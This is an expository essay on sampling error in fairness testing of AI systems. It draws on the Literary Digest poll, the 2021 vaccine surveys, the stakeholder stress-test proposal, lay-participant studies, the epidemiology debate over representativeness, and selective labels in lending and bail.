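In 1924 and 1928 the poll's Republican lean only made the winner's lead look bigger. In 1928 the Digest overstated the Republican share in every state and put Hoover's national lead at 27.6 points when the real lead was 17.4. It still picked the right winner in all but four states. The magazine subtracted its five-point error in Hoover's share from 100 and called the poll 95 percent accurate.

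In 1932 a critic named Robinson pointed out that an error in a candidate's share would make a state-by-state forecast wrong only when the election was close, and neither the 1924 nor the 1928 election had been. Naming the winner was an easy test even in 1936. Roosevelt won 62.5 percent of the two-party vote, so a poll could have understated his share by 12 points and still named the right winner. If the Digest had repeated its 1928 error, it would have called the election correctly and its reputation would have survived.

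Errors in opposite directions also cancelled out in the near-perfect average of 1932. The poll overstated Hoover's support in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, as the editors had suspected, but it showed Roosevelt winning Pennsylvania, which he lost. In Seattle it gave Roosevelt 65.4 percent, and he got 61.6. The editors recalled the Seattle figures in October 1936, when their new poll put Landon ahead there with 58.5 percent. They asked, "Are we overestimating Mr. Landon now?" and replied that they saw no reason to think so.

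Correcting for past errors would not have prevented the wrong forecast in 1936. Robinson had suggested subtracting each state's error in one poll from the result of the next. Chance and colleagues tried this and found that it cut the typical error in the winner's lead from 12 points to 6 in 1928, but overcorrected in 1932. In 1936 it would have changed the forecast in only five states and left Landon the winner, because the state errors that year bore little resemblance to those of 1932, as the last correlation in the table shows. The editors could have learned from their past errors that their method leaned Republican, but not that the lean was about to become so large. Past errors help predict the next one only while the same kinds of people keep replying, and the editors could not check that from the ballots.

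### Vaccine surveys in 2021

The US COVID-19 vaccination campaign gave researchers another official count to check surveys against. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, published in Nature, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three online surveys meant to describe American adults with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of first doses. The comparison covered January to May 2021.

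| Survey | Responses | Where the respondents came from | Overestimate by mid-May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 per wave | households with a known email address or mobile number | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | a standing panel recruited by post | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges that should contain the truth 95 times in 100, included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph, and they missed the CDC figure. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses in April had an effective sample size of less than 10.

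Both large surveys had gaps in their sampling frames as well as missing replies. The Census Bureau had an email address or mobile number for only about 81 percent of the households in its address file. Ipsos, however, recruited the Axios–Ipsos panel from a list of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had no internet at home. Without the 21 such people in one March wave, the panel's estimate would have been half a percentage point further from the truth.

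Weighting explains some, but not most, of the difference between the surveys. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. The Household Pulse weighted by education and race, yet still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the small Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey mainly did. It then overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for Facebook. How each survey recruited people evidently mattered more than how it weighted their answers.

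The CDC's numbers were imperfect, but even if they were off by 5 percent, the Facebook survey's error in May would have been between 14 and 20 points, so the conclusion holds. A small sample does not make a survey accurate either. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC figure.

### Errors in a difference

The designers of the Facebook survey accepted that it overstated vaccination but objected to judging it on that alone. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) argued in *Big data, big problems*, a response to an earlier draft of the Nature article, that they had built the survey to detect changes and compare places. A constant error does not affect these comparisons, because it cancels out when one figure is subtracted from another. They measured how well the survey ranked the states by vaccination rate, on a scale where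 1 is perfect agreement with the CDC. The score was low in March, when most adults were not yet eligible and the states differed little, but reached 0.8 by early May. They calculated that matching the survey's ranking in the summer would have taken a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 people. The published Nature article reports a similar improvement, from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May.

This objection matters for fairness tests because a fairness gap is also a difference, between two groups' error rates. If a test set makes a system's error rate look five points too high for both men and women, the measured gap is still correct. The error in the measured gap is the measurement error for one group minus the measurement error for the other.

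Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, tested how far such errors cancel in practice. They first confirmed the original problem in India, where a Facebook survey with a median of 25,000 responses overstated vaccination by 39 percentage points and had an effective sample size of 2. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people was off by 16 points. In the American Facebook data, the typical error was 18 points for the overall vaccination rate and 3 points for the difference between men and women. The effective sample size was 7 for the overall rate and about 2,000 for the difference.

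That is an improvement, but estimates of differences can still be wrong. The survey correctly found that women were more likely to be vaccinated, but it understated the difference. A three-point error could hide or double the gap between men and women in the earlier example of the bank's lending system, because that gap is also three points. The errors cancel only when selection affects both groups alike. Someone who collects most test cases for one group from complaints and most for the other from ordinary records should expect very little of the error to cancel.

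Estimates of change over time have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues found that the American survey's estimates of the weekly rise in vaccination were typically off by only 0.7 points. But errors in the same direction accumulate, and 0.7 points a week comes to about ten points over the fourteen weeks they studied. The survey could therefore follow the trend closely, as its designers said, and still exaggerate the total rise, as Bradley and colleagues found.

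### Looking for selection error inside the sample

Meng shows that a sample's data defect correlation cannot be calculated from the sample alone, because it compares people in the sample with people outside it. The figure of −0.094 for the Digest comes from working backward from the election result, so the editors could not have computed it in October. To estimate it then, they would have needed evidence from outside the ballots, such as interviews with a random selection of the people who had not replied.

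The same is true of any measurement that depends on which cases reached the person measuring, including tests of AI. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) simulated biased selection from rated AI conversations and found that the error persisted as the sample grew. A developer who adds a million more cases from the same source will get a more precise figure for that source. Repeating reassuring tests that nobody compared with an outside count adds no evidence that the source resembles the people the system will judge.

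## What is a stakeholder's own fairness test, and what can its result show?

A developer who tests a lending system on the bank's own records learns mostly about the people in those records. One remedy is to let other parties contribute their own examples. In *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues at Meta (2022) explained how this could work. They wanted every claim that a system is fair to be accompanied by the question "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?"

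### The stress-test proposal

Under the proposal, each stakeholder puts together one or more *stress tests*. A stress test is a collection of real examples that reflects the stakeholder's interests, even if those conflict with somebody else's. Activists, journalists, expert witnesses in court, company ethics teams and single individuals can all write one. The procedure is:

1. The stakeholder collects the examples, records the right answer for each, and sets a passing value, normally a share of correct answers.
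2. The developer runs the system on the examples.
3. The system passes if it reaches the value and fails if it doesn't.
4. The stakeholders discuss the results with the developer. They may ask for better training data, a different design or a narrower use, or argue that nobody should use machine learning for the task at all.

If S is a collection of stress tests, the system is *fair with respect to S* when it passes every test in S. Under this definition, "fair" has no meaning without such a collection.

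Suppose an advocacy group collects 50 loan applications from self-employed women who all repaid, and sets the passing value at 95 percent. If the bank's system marks four of them as likely to default, it is right about 46, or 92 percent, and fails. If the system still passes every test its developer wrote, it is fair with respect to those tests but not to a collection that includes the group's.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues objected to the field's reliance on *fairness metrics*, formulas that compare a system's scores or errors across groups. They considered these formulas too rigid for an idea that varies by setting, and too easy to satisfy without being fair. One metric, independence, requires scores to have the same distribution in every group. A court could satisfy it by deciding every case with a coin toss, which would be unjust to defendants. Most stakeholders also have little part in applying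 these metrics, because calculating one requires both the system and the data, and the company that provides the system often owns both.

Their main example is the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS satisfied a different metric. Lopez-Paz and colleagues complain that the two sides argued at length about metrics but hardly discussed which defendants the figures described. A program that satisfied a given metric in Broward County, Florida, could well fail it in another state.

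The alternative, stress testing, comes from research on *domain generalisation*, the study of whether a system trained on data from one setting still works on data from another. Researchers in that field had tried many formulas during training, but they always judged the result by running the system on new data. A stress test applies the same check to fairness. The stakeholder can write one without knowing anyone's race or sex, since it can consist of records of defendants from another state or photographs taken in poor light.

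Stakeholders can keep their examples hidden from the people who train the system, so that nobody can tune it to pass. Under the proposal, the developer would also sign each prediction with a digital key derived from one exact version of the system. This ties the prediction to that version and guards against the developer quietly changing the system after a complaint. A dishonest developer could still make the key from one version and the predictions from another, so the researchers suggest that independent experts check both under oath.

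A stress test can be any size, including a single example. Splitting a test of 100 examples into 100 tests of one example each requires the system to get every example right. A system that is right 99 percent of the time will almost certainly pass a 100-example test with a passing value of 95 percent, but it has only about a 37 percent chance of getting all 100 right. Lopez-Paz and colleagues want stakeholders to have this option because some mistakes are intolerable even once. Giving one person in a photograph a non-human label barely changes a system's average error, but they consider it enough to make the whole system unacceptable.

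### The limits its designers name, and one they don't

Lopez-Paz and colleagues admit that many stakeholders can't run a test at all. A bank does not let outsiders query its lending system, and anyone who sends thousands of queries to a system over the internet may get into legal trouble. They think legislation could help.

A stakeholder could also use fabricated examples to produce a false result, since researchers know how to alter an image or a record slightly so that a system misjudges it. The proposal therefore rules out synthetic, doctored or wrongly labelled examples. Where the stakes are high, the stakeholder might have to vouch for the examples under oath.

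They also decline to combine the results into one score. They expect stakeholders to disagree, and they think a single number would hide the disagreement, so they want developers to list each test's result separately. (Whether several one-sided tests can correct one another is a separate question.)

They invite every stakeholder to take part and write that "everyone is responsible for the curation of reliable stress tests", but they don't discuss how the result changes when a stakeholder never submits a test. They come closest in the passage on access, which concerns people who want to test a system and can't.

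The omission matters because adding a test to S can change the verdict from fair to unfair, but never the reverse. A group that submits no test therefore has the same effect on the verdict as a group whose test the system passes. If nobody submits a test, the system counts as fair. Listing the tests separately reduces the danger because readers can see who submitted one, but they can't see who didn't unless somebody also lists the people the system affects. That list would serve as a sampling frame, and the proposal does not call for one.

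### What lay participants have been able to choose

Recent experiments have let people without AI training help judge fairness, though in a narrower role than the 2022 proposal would give them. Most come from a group at the University of Glasgow and the technology company Fujitsu. In the first, *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), 18 people picked fairness metrics for a credit-rating system, set thresholds, and then negotiated a joint choice in teams.

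In a later, larger study, *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people who might one day apply for a loan, for sessions of nearly two hours each. The researchers used the German Credit dataset, a standard set of 1,000 credit records with 20 features such as age, savings and purpose of the loan. They trained a simple model to rate each applicant's credit as good or bad and set aside 200 records as the test set, of which the model rated 76 percent correctly. Participants could look through all 200 cases. They chose the features on which the system should not discriminate, paired each with a metric, and stated how much unfairness they would accept. The analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants, because the other four judged the system by the information it used rather than by its results.

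These 26 people wanted to check far more features for unfairness than specialists usually do. Specialists who work with this dataset tend to check age, gender and sometimes whether the applicant is a foreign worker. The participants chose an average of six features each, and between them they chose 19 of the 20. Fifteen wanted to check whether the system treated people with and without a registered telephone differently, a feature that one participant called "nonsense". The most popular metric was counterfactual fairness, which requires the decision on a person to stay the same when only one feature changes. Nobody chose demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups and is among the metrics specialists use most.

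Participants were also strict, accepting average deviations of only about 3 to 6 percent for the pairings they chose most often. Specialists commonly allow 10 percent, and a legal benchmark in the United States allows 20. A test set of 200 cases is too small to show whether a model meets such tight limits for applicants in general. If the cases divided evenly into two groups and the model was wrong about 24 percent of each, the margin of error on the gap between the groups would be about 12 percentage points. With a three-point limit, the test can show only whether the model treated these 200 applicants equally.

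In a second study that year, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) went further and let 18 people invent their own criteria. The participants produced 47. Only 15 used an existing metric unchanged, and 18 were rules about how the model should work, such as a ban on training it with gender or telephone ownership. Participants could also redefine the groups. Specialists who use this dataset usually treat applicants under 25 as the age group that needs protection, and one participant added people over 65.

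In neither study could participants choose the examples.

| | Groups to compare | Measure of fairness | Passing value | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Paz and colleagues (proposal) | Stakeholder | Stakeholder | Stakeholder | Stakeholder |
| Luo and colleagues (26 people) | Participants picked features; researchers had drawn the groups | Participants | Participants | Researchers |
| Luo and colleagues (18 people) | Participants | Participants | Participants | Researchers |

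One participant in the second study said, "I'm an immigrant. I was rejected before for that reason." This person could ask the researchers to check for bias against foreign workers, but could not add the rejected application to the test. The check would use only the foreign workers already in the dataset. Control over metrics and thresholds benefits people subject to these systems' decisions, but it does not fill any gaps in the dataset's coverage.

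The studies' own samples need similar care. Of the 30 people in the larger study, 29 had a university degree and 19 were in their twenties. Luo and colleagues show convincingly that some members of the public care about features that specialists ignore, but their figures can't be used to estimate how many do. They present the work as a qualitative study.

### Why one example can be enough

A good objection to comparing stakeholder tests with the Digest's poll is that some tests don't need a representative sample. The Digest needed a sample that resembled the voters because it wanted to know what share of them supported each candidate. Somebody who wants to show that a system has a serious fault needs only one example. If a photo program gives a person a non-human label, one photograph proves that it can happen. The photograph doesn't have to be typical, and it doesn't matter where the stakeholder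 found it or how many other people sent in nothing.

An *existence finding* shows that a system fails on some real cases, without claiming how common they are. A *prevalence estimate* claims how often a system fails in a stated population. The Digest's ballots would have supported existence findings. They showed correctly that Landon had about 1.3 million supporters, and nearly 17 million people went on to vote for him. The magazine erred by treating his share of the ballots as his share of the electorate.

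Examples chosen by a stakeholder can be much better than a random sample for finding rare failures. If a fault affects one case in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 cases has about a 1 percent chance of including an affected case. Someone who has suffered from the fault can supply an example immediately. A rule that test sets must always be random would prevent testers from using what such people know.

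Existence findings can also set a minimum for the error rate. Suppose an advocacy group finds 300 people who repaid similar loans from other lenders after the bank's system refused them. If the bank refused 50,000 people in that period, the system was wrong about at least 0.6 percent of them. The list doesn't set a maximum, so the true figure could be 1 percent or 40 percent. The number of people on the list also depends partly on how widely the group advertised.

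The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who dismisses a stakeholder's test merely because its examples are unrepresentative. But the objection is limited, because many claims about fairness concern a difference between groups, which a single error usually can't establish. In the earlier bank example, the system wrongly marked 80 men and 110 women in the developer's test as likely to default. A men's group could publish the 80 cases and a women's group the 110. Every case on both lists would be a real failure, but a reader who saw only the men's list might conclude that the system was biased against men. To learn which group fares worse, the reader needs each group's error rate, which depends on the cases the system got right as well as those it got wrong.

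Lopez-Paz and colleagues sometimes blur this distinction. They list well-known complaints about unfair systems and match each with a set of examples on which the system seems to fail. For the COMPAS complaint, the set is Black defendants who did not reoffend. A test using only this set could show that COMPAS often misclassified them. But the complaint was that it misclassified them twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend, and testing that requires both groups. They do acknowledge that another class of complaints, such as those about which neighbourhoods a company serves, requires two or more datasets.

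A tester can show unequal treatment with a single case by submitting a loan application twice, changing only the applicant's recorded sex. If the decision changes, the system's output depends on sex, at least for that application. This is the idea behind counterfactual fairness, the metric that lay participants liked best. Yet the 2022 proposal seems to exclude this test, because an application with one detail altered is not a real example. The ban on synthetic examples protects developers against trickery, but it also prevents stakeholders from offering the most direct evidence they could. An exception for edits that anyone can inspect would be sensible.

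### What follows from a fail and from a pass

If a system needed 48 correct answers out of 50 to pass a stress test and gave 46, it misjudged four real people, however the stakeholder picked them. That finding can be wrong if the recorded answers contain mistakes, which is a particular worry when the test includes refused loan applicants.

A pass shows only that the system made few enough mistakes on the chosen cases. Whether it does as well on other cases depends on how they compare with the chosen ones, and the test gives no information about that.

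If a tester draws 100 cases at random from all of a bank's applications and finds no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3 percent. A system that failed in 3 percent of cases would show no failures in such a test less than one time in twenty (0.97^100 is about 0.048). Finding no failures in 100 handpicked cases doesn't set a limit on the overall failure rate, because the person who picked them may have avoided cases likely to fail or not known where to look.

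A pass on a handpicked test can still be useful evidence. If a hostile, well-informed critic spends months looking for failures and finds none, that is some evidence that failures are rare or hard to reach. A pass on the developer's own test is much weaker evidence, because the developer gains from passing. For the same reason, a developer's report that its system failed deserves more attention than usual. But these are judgments about how hard somebody searched, and nobody can convert them into an error rate with a margin of error.

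Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that people may trust a system more as it passes more tests, because it becomes harder for the system to be right for the wrong reasons. That is reasonable if each new test covers cases unlike those in the others. If ten stakeholders draw their tests from the same kind of people, passing all ten gives little more reason for trust than passing one.

### When epidemiologists argued against representative samples

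Epidemiologists have had a similar argument about whether a study needs a representative sample. Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013), in *Why representativeness should be avoided*, held that representativeness is "not a reasonable aim for a scientific study". They pointed out that immunologists deliberately experiment on very unrepresentative hamsters. To find out whether one thing causes another, a scientist needs a fair comparison between those exposed to the possible cause and those not exposed. In their view, a representative sample describes one population at one time, while a well-controlled comparison can reveal something general about nature.

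In the same article, they made an exception, writing that representativeness "may be essential for conducting opinion polls, or for public-health applications". Without that exception, if they are right, a critic of stakeholder tests might seem to be demanding something that good science does without.

The journal's three invited replies broadly supported the argument about causes, and two restated the exception. Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, cited UK Biobank, a very large British health study in which only about 5.5 percent of the people approached took part. He thought its comparisons could still be valid, just as doctors apply drug trial results to patients who differ from those in the trial. But he wrote that representativeness "is critical" when a study sets out "to measure the frequency of something". He added that researchers often hope one study will serve both purposes,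 but that the best designs for the two usually conflict.

Nohr and Olsen (2013), in *Epidemiologists have debated representativeness for more than 40 years*, called representativeness "an overrated principle". They drew on the Danish National Birth Cohort, a study of pregnant women and their children. About 60 percent of the women invited had joined, and 40 to 50 percent of participants had skipped particular follow-ups, yet the links between exposures and illnesses had changed little. They still considered representative sampling appropriate for estimating how common a disease is in a given population. In their rebuttal, *When it comes to scientific inference*, Rothman and colleagues (2013) welcomed the three invited replies as agreeing with them. Other epidemiologists objected that, even in studies of causes, volunteers may differ from other people in ways that distort a comparison, for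 example if the heavy drinkers who join a health study are unusually healthy.

Even the people who argued hardest against representative samples would have wanted one for the Digest's question. Bit by Bit, a textbook on social research, makes a similar distinction. It praises Doll and Hill, who studied smoking and death among British doctors, for their careful use of an unrepresentative group. Its example of what can go wrong is a study of more than 100,000 tweets about the 2009 German election. The study found that each party's share of mentions matched its share of the vote, so tweets seemed to be a free replacement for opinion polls.

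It is less obvious whether a claim about a fairness gap needs a representative sample. A gap is a comparison, and Rothman and colleagues held that comparisons don't need representative samples. Their view holds for a claim about how the system operates, for example that it lowers an applicant's score when the recorded sex changes from male to female. A tester can establish this by experiment on almost any application.

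A stakeholder's test cannot by itself show the size of the gap across all of a bank's applicants. Nohr and Olsen note that the strength of a link between a cause and a disease depends on how common the disease's other causes are in the population, so an estimate from one population may not hold in another. The same is true of fairness gaps. Suppose a lending system's error rate is the same for men and women with long credit histories, but 12 percentage points higher for women than for men when the history is short. An advocacy group that collects only short histories will measure a gap of 12 points, while a developer who tests only long-standing customers will measure none. Both figures are right for the applicants they describe. If a quarter of the men and a quarter of the women who apply have short histories, the gap across all applicants is 0.25 × 12 = 3 points, but calculating it from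 the two tests requires knowing that share.

The dispute continued over this kind of variation. Two epidemiologists, Stang and Jöckel, defended representative samples, and Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher (2014) replied with *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups*. According to *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, their position was that several unrepresentative samples, each from one age group for instance, may reveal an effect that one pooled sample would hide. This is good advice for anyone who tests an AI system, since a random sample of all applicants may contain very few members of a small group. But it only supports studying each group separately and in sufficient numbers, not picking the easiest or hardest cases within a group and reporting the result as the group's error rate.

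Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, suggests that researchers stop describing studies as representative and instead report *transportability*, meaning whether and why a result from one population should hold in another. This would suit stakeholder tests well, because a group that publishes its 50 applications could state which other applicants it expects the result to fit and why, and critics could then dispute its reasons.

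### What "representative" has meant

In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace the history of the word "representative" and find no single precise meaning. A representative sample may be typical, match the population's proportions, or include a wide range of people. In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman applied the word to the method of selection rather than to the sample. In his usage, a representative method can produce a sample with quite different proportions from the population, as long as the researcher knows each person's chance of selection and can correct for it.

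The word can also make a study seem more authoritative than it may be. After 1936, Gallup told the public that the Digest had cared too much about numbers and too little about representativeness. The headline of his 1938 New York Times article included the words "Numbers Not Important". Yet Chasalow and Levy cite the historian Sarah Igo's finding that Gallup's own early polls included too few women, immigrants and African Americans, partly because these people did not match the pollsters' idea of a voter.

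In machine learning, some researchers call a dataset "representative" if it mirrors the population, and others if it has equal numbers from every group, which may require including far more members of small groups than their share of the population. The developer's test of 1,000 men and 1,000 women is representative in the second sense. Equal numbers don't distort the fairness gap, because the tester calculates each group's error rate separately, but they would distort the overall error rate. If 70 percent of applicants are men, the system's error rates of 8 percent for men and 11 percent for women give an overall rate of 8.9 percent, but counting all the errors in the test together gives 9.5 percent.

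Chasalow and Levy also describe a case that closely resembles the stress-test proposal. In 1862 the magazine American Agriculturist asked its readers in every town to choose a man of good judgment to report on the local crops. The US Department of Agriculture soon took over the method and built a network of volunteer reporters. The department valued these men because they knew more than most about their neighbours' fields, and nobody expected them to resemble other farmers. By the 1920s it had found the reports inaccurate, partly because neighbours misled the reporters, and it began to ask farmers only about their own farms. Each farmer was now a member of a sample rather than an expert, so the department had to consider whether the farmers who reported were like those who didn't. Eventually it adopted probability sampling, in which every farm on the list has a known chance of selection.

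A stakeholder who writes a stress test is like the early crop reporter. An activist or a journalist may know where a system goes wrong far better than a random sample could reveal, and that knowledge is all they need to show that a failure exists. The problem arises when somebody counts their examples as though they had been drawn at random, like farms from a list.

### Which fairness claims need a frame

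The table sorts some common claims by whether the person making them needs either a complete count of all cases or a list of the population and a known way of choosing from it.

| Claim | Needs a frame? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The program gave this person a non-human label." | No | One real case proves it. |
| "The system was wrong about at least 300 applicants." | No | The 300 cases set a minimum, whoever collected them. |
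| "Changing only the recorded sex changed this decision." | No | The tester compares the system with itself. |
| "The system got 46 of our 50 examples right." | No | The claim stops at the 50 examples. |
| "The system is wrong about 11 percent of women who would repay." | Yes | A rate depends on the cases nobody sent in. |
| "The system makes more mistakes on women than on men." | Yes | It compares two rates. |
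| "The gap has narrowed since last year." | Usually | Without a frame, the tester must show that the way cases reached the test has not changed. |
| "Failures of this kind are rare." | Yes | A pass on chosen examples sets no upper limit. |
| "The system never fails in this way." | A frame is not enough | A random sample can show that failures are uncommon, but only a check of every case can rule them out. |

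## Whom does a test set leave out when one party picks the examples?

When a single stakeholder builds a test set, the sampling frame is the cases that stakeholder can obtain. Cases can drop out at four steps between the target population and the finished test.

### Four steps from the population to the test

Only people and groups who count as stakeholders can contribute examples. A developer who invites outside tests must decide whom to invite, and people can ask to take part only if they know the system exists. A job applicant whom a screening program rejects may never learn that software was involved. The Digest's staff likewise decided which lists to use, and the voters missing from those lists had no say in that decision.

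A recognised stakeholder can still test only the cases it has access to. A bank has its own loan applications but not those of other banks. Drawing cases from the stakeholder's own records is the step that most resembles the Digest's use of address lists, because a case outside those records cannot enter the test.

The stakeholder then selects some of the cases it can reach. The Digest did little selecting at this step. It mailed a ballot to nearly everyone on the list it compiled, and where it took only some names, as in Chicago, it followed a fixed rule. Someone writing a fairness test often picks cases one at a time and may prefer the clearest ones, or the ones that suit their argument. Such preferences are a source of error that the Digest's mailing mostly lacked.

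Each selected case also needs a correct answer to compare with the system's answer. Everyone on the Digest's list could say how they meant to vote, so an answer existed even if they never returned the card. But a bank can't find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

### Three parties and their lists

A developer, a lender and an advocacy group would each draw on a different list.

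| Party | List it draws on | People missing from the list | Cases without a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a dictation program | Its users' recordings | People who never used the program or gave it up | Recordings that nobody has transcribed |
| Lender | Past applications | People who never applied | Applicants the lender refused |
| Advocacy group | Its members | People who never heard of the group or didn't join | Refusals that nobody can show were wrong |

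The developer's list can hide the failures a fairness test should find, because people stop using a program that doesn't work for them. Suppose 1,000 people with a regional accent try the dictation program. It gets 5 percent of words wrong for 600 of them and 30 percent wrong for the other 400, an average of 15 percent. If 300 of those 400 stop using it, the average among the remaining 700 people is (600 × 5 + 100 × 30) / 700, or 8.6 percent. The developer's records would then show a lower error rate even though the program hadn't changed.

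Employers must also decide whom the test should describe. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) asks whether the target population for a hiring system should be the people who apply to one company or everyone who applies for similar jobs. The choice matters because people may decide where to apply based on their chances of success. If a company has a reputation for rejecting older applicants, many older people won't apply, and even a complete record of its applications would leave them out.

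An advocacy group's membership list has a direct precedent in 1936, since the Digest took some of its addresses from the rosters of clubs and associations. People often join a group because something has gone wrong for them, so its members probably include more victims of the system's mistakes than the public does. The group can also reach people whom the bank cannot, such as applicants refused by several lenders. But it has too few records of members whom the system treated correctly to calculate an error rate. (Some members will also choose not to send in their cases, which is a separate problem.)

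### When the correct answer never arrives

A *label* is the recorded correct answer to a case, and *selective labels* arise when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. The problem is common outside lending. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and social media moderation. A hospital, for instance, has laboratory test results only for patients whose doctor ordered the test.

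Glauner, Valtchev and State (2018), in *Impact of Biases in Big Data*, compare the Digest poll with the data developers use for machine learning. Their account of 1936 follows the disputed textbook story, but they give a useful example from electricity supply. A power company confirms electricity theft only by sending an inspector, and companies have tended to concentrate inspections on certain kinds of customers. The results therefore contain little information about other customers, whether they are used to train a system or to test one.

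The effect on a fairness gap can be large. In the earlier example of the bank, the system was wrong about 8 percent of the men and 11 percent of the women who had repaid their loans. Suppose the bank's staff had originally accepted 80 percent of the men who would have repaid, but only 60 percent of such women. If the system would also wrongly mark 40 percent of the missing people of either sex, its true error rates are:

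- men: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 40 = 14.4 percent
- women: 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 40 = 22.6 percent

The fairness gap is then 8.2 points, compared with the 3 points the developer measured. But if the staff had turned down many plainly reliable women, the system might wrongly mark only 5 percent of those women. The women's error rate would then be 8.6 percent, and the system would be harder on men. Without any assumption about the missing people, the gap could be anywhere from 20 points against men to 40 points against women.

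The test becomes useless once the system makes the decisions. If the bank refuses everyone the system marks as likely to default, nobody it marks wrongly gets a loan. The repayment records then contain no wrongful refusals, so a test on people who repaid would give an error rate of zero for every group. The Digest's lists had no such connection with its question, because the compilers of telephone books did not select people by how they would vote.

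*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a fairness measure taken only on accepted people misses any disparity among the rejected. It also distinguishes answers that exist but are hidden, such as whether a patient has an undiagnosed disease, from answers that exist only if the person is accepted. Loan repayment is in the second group, so even an honest refused applicant could not supply the missing answer, whereas a voter who threw away a Digest ballot could have.

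One fairness measure, the approval rate, avoids the problem. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that a tester can compare approval rates across all applicants because the comparison doesn't depend on who repaid. But a group's low approval rate may reflect differences in creditworthiness rather than discrimination, as Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*.

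Their own study shows the limits of a lender's records. An American online lender gave them 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including ones it had refused, and a separate set of 79,251 loans made in 2019. Only the 2019 loans came with repayment records, so the main analysis used those. Lenders in the US aren't allowed to ask applicants about race or gender, so the lender had estimated race from surnames and locations, and gender from first names.

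Loans to Black borrowers earned the lender 7.7 percent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3 percent and loans to women 9.1 percent. Coots and colleagues conclude that the lender's pricing favoured Black borrowers and men, because its system underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. People who received loans are a suitable population for studying loan prices. But applicants whom the lender wrongly refused produced no profit or loss, so these figures can't show whether the refusals were fair.

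Lenders often try to fill in the missing outcomes with *reject inference*, a set of methods for estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) examines records from a German bank that had 9,780 applicants and accepted 4,000, of whom 169 defaulted. It concludes that these data do not determine the quantity the correction is supposed to recover. Different assumptions about the other 5,780 applicants can fit the records equally well.

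### How far missing answers change a fairness gap

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) measured what happens when a tester uses only people who received loans. The data covered 7,414 applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia from people new to the bank. The bank funded 44.9 percent of them, and 2 percent of the funded loans defaulted within five months. People from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7 percent of applicants but 19.7 percent of those who received a loan.

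Nobody knew whether the applicants without loans would have defaulted, so the experiment was partly a simulation. Coston and colleagues used a fifth of the applications to estimate how applicants' details affected their chances of getting a loan and of defaulting. They used these estimates to simulate a lending decision and an outcome for every applicant. They then trained several scoring models and tested each one twice, once on all the applicants in a test set and once on only those with a loan. Testing only on people with loans understated the gap between disadvantaged and other regions for every model and made some models look more accurate than they were.

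The direction makes sense, because a lender removes the applicants who look riskiest, and the groups differ less among those who remain. The experiment has two limitations. The gap was the difference in average predicted risk, which requires no repayment data, so the bank could have avoided the error by scoring every applicant. The artificial outcomes came from a model of people who had received loans, so the simulation assumed that refused applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as accepted applicants with the same recorded details. If loan officers had noticed something that the records lacked, the true error could be larger or smaller.

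*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) found a much weaker effect in a study of bail in New York City. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, the court never learns whether the defendant would have missed a hearing or been arrested again. The study used 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges. Within each court and period, cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others.

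A judge who released everybody would reveal the misconduct rate of all defendants. No judge did, so Arnold and colleagues plotted the results of judges with different release rates and extended the trend to a rate of 100 percent. They then tested an algorithm that recommended releasing 73 percent of defendants, the same share as the judges did. It recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Most of that gap came from defendants who would have missed a hearing or been rearrested if released. The estimates imply that the algorithm recommended releasing about 65 percent of the white defendants in this group and 49 percent of the Black defendants.

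When the researchers repeated the calculation using only the people judges had released, the gap was 1.2 points smaller, but a tester who used only those people would still have found most of the discrimination. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and the researchers call the scope for bias small.

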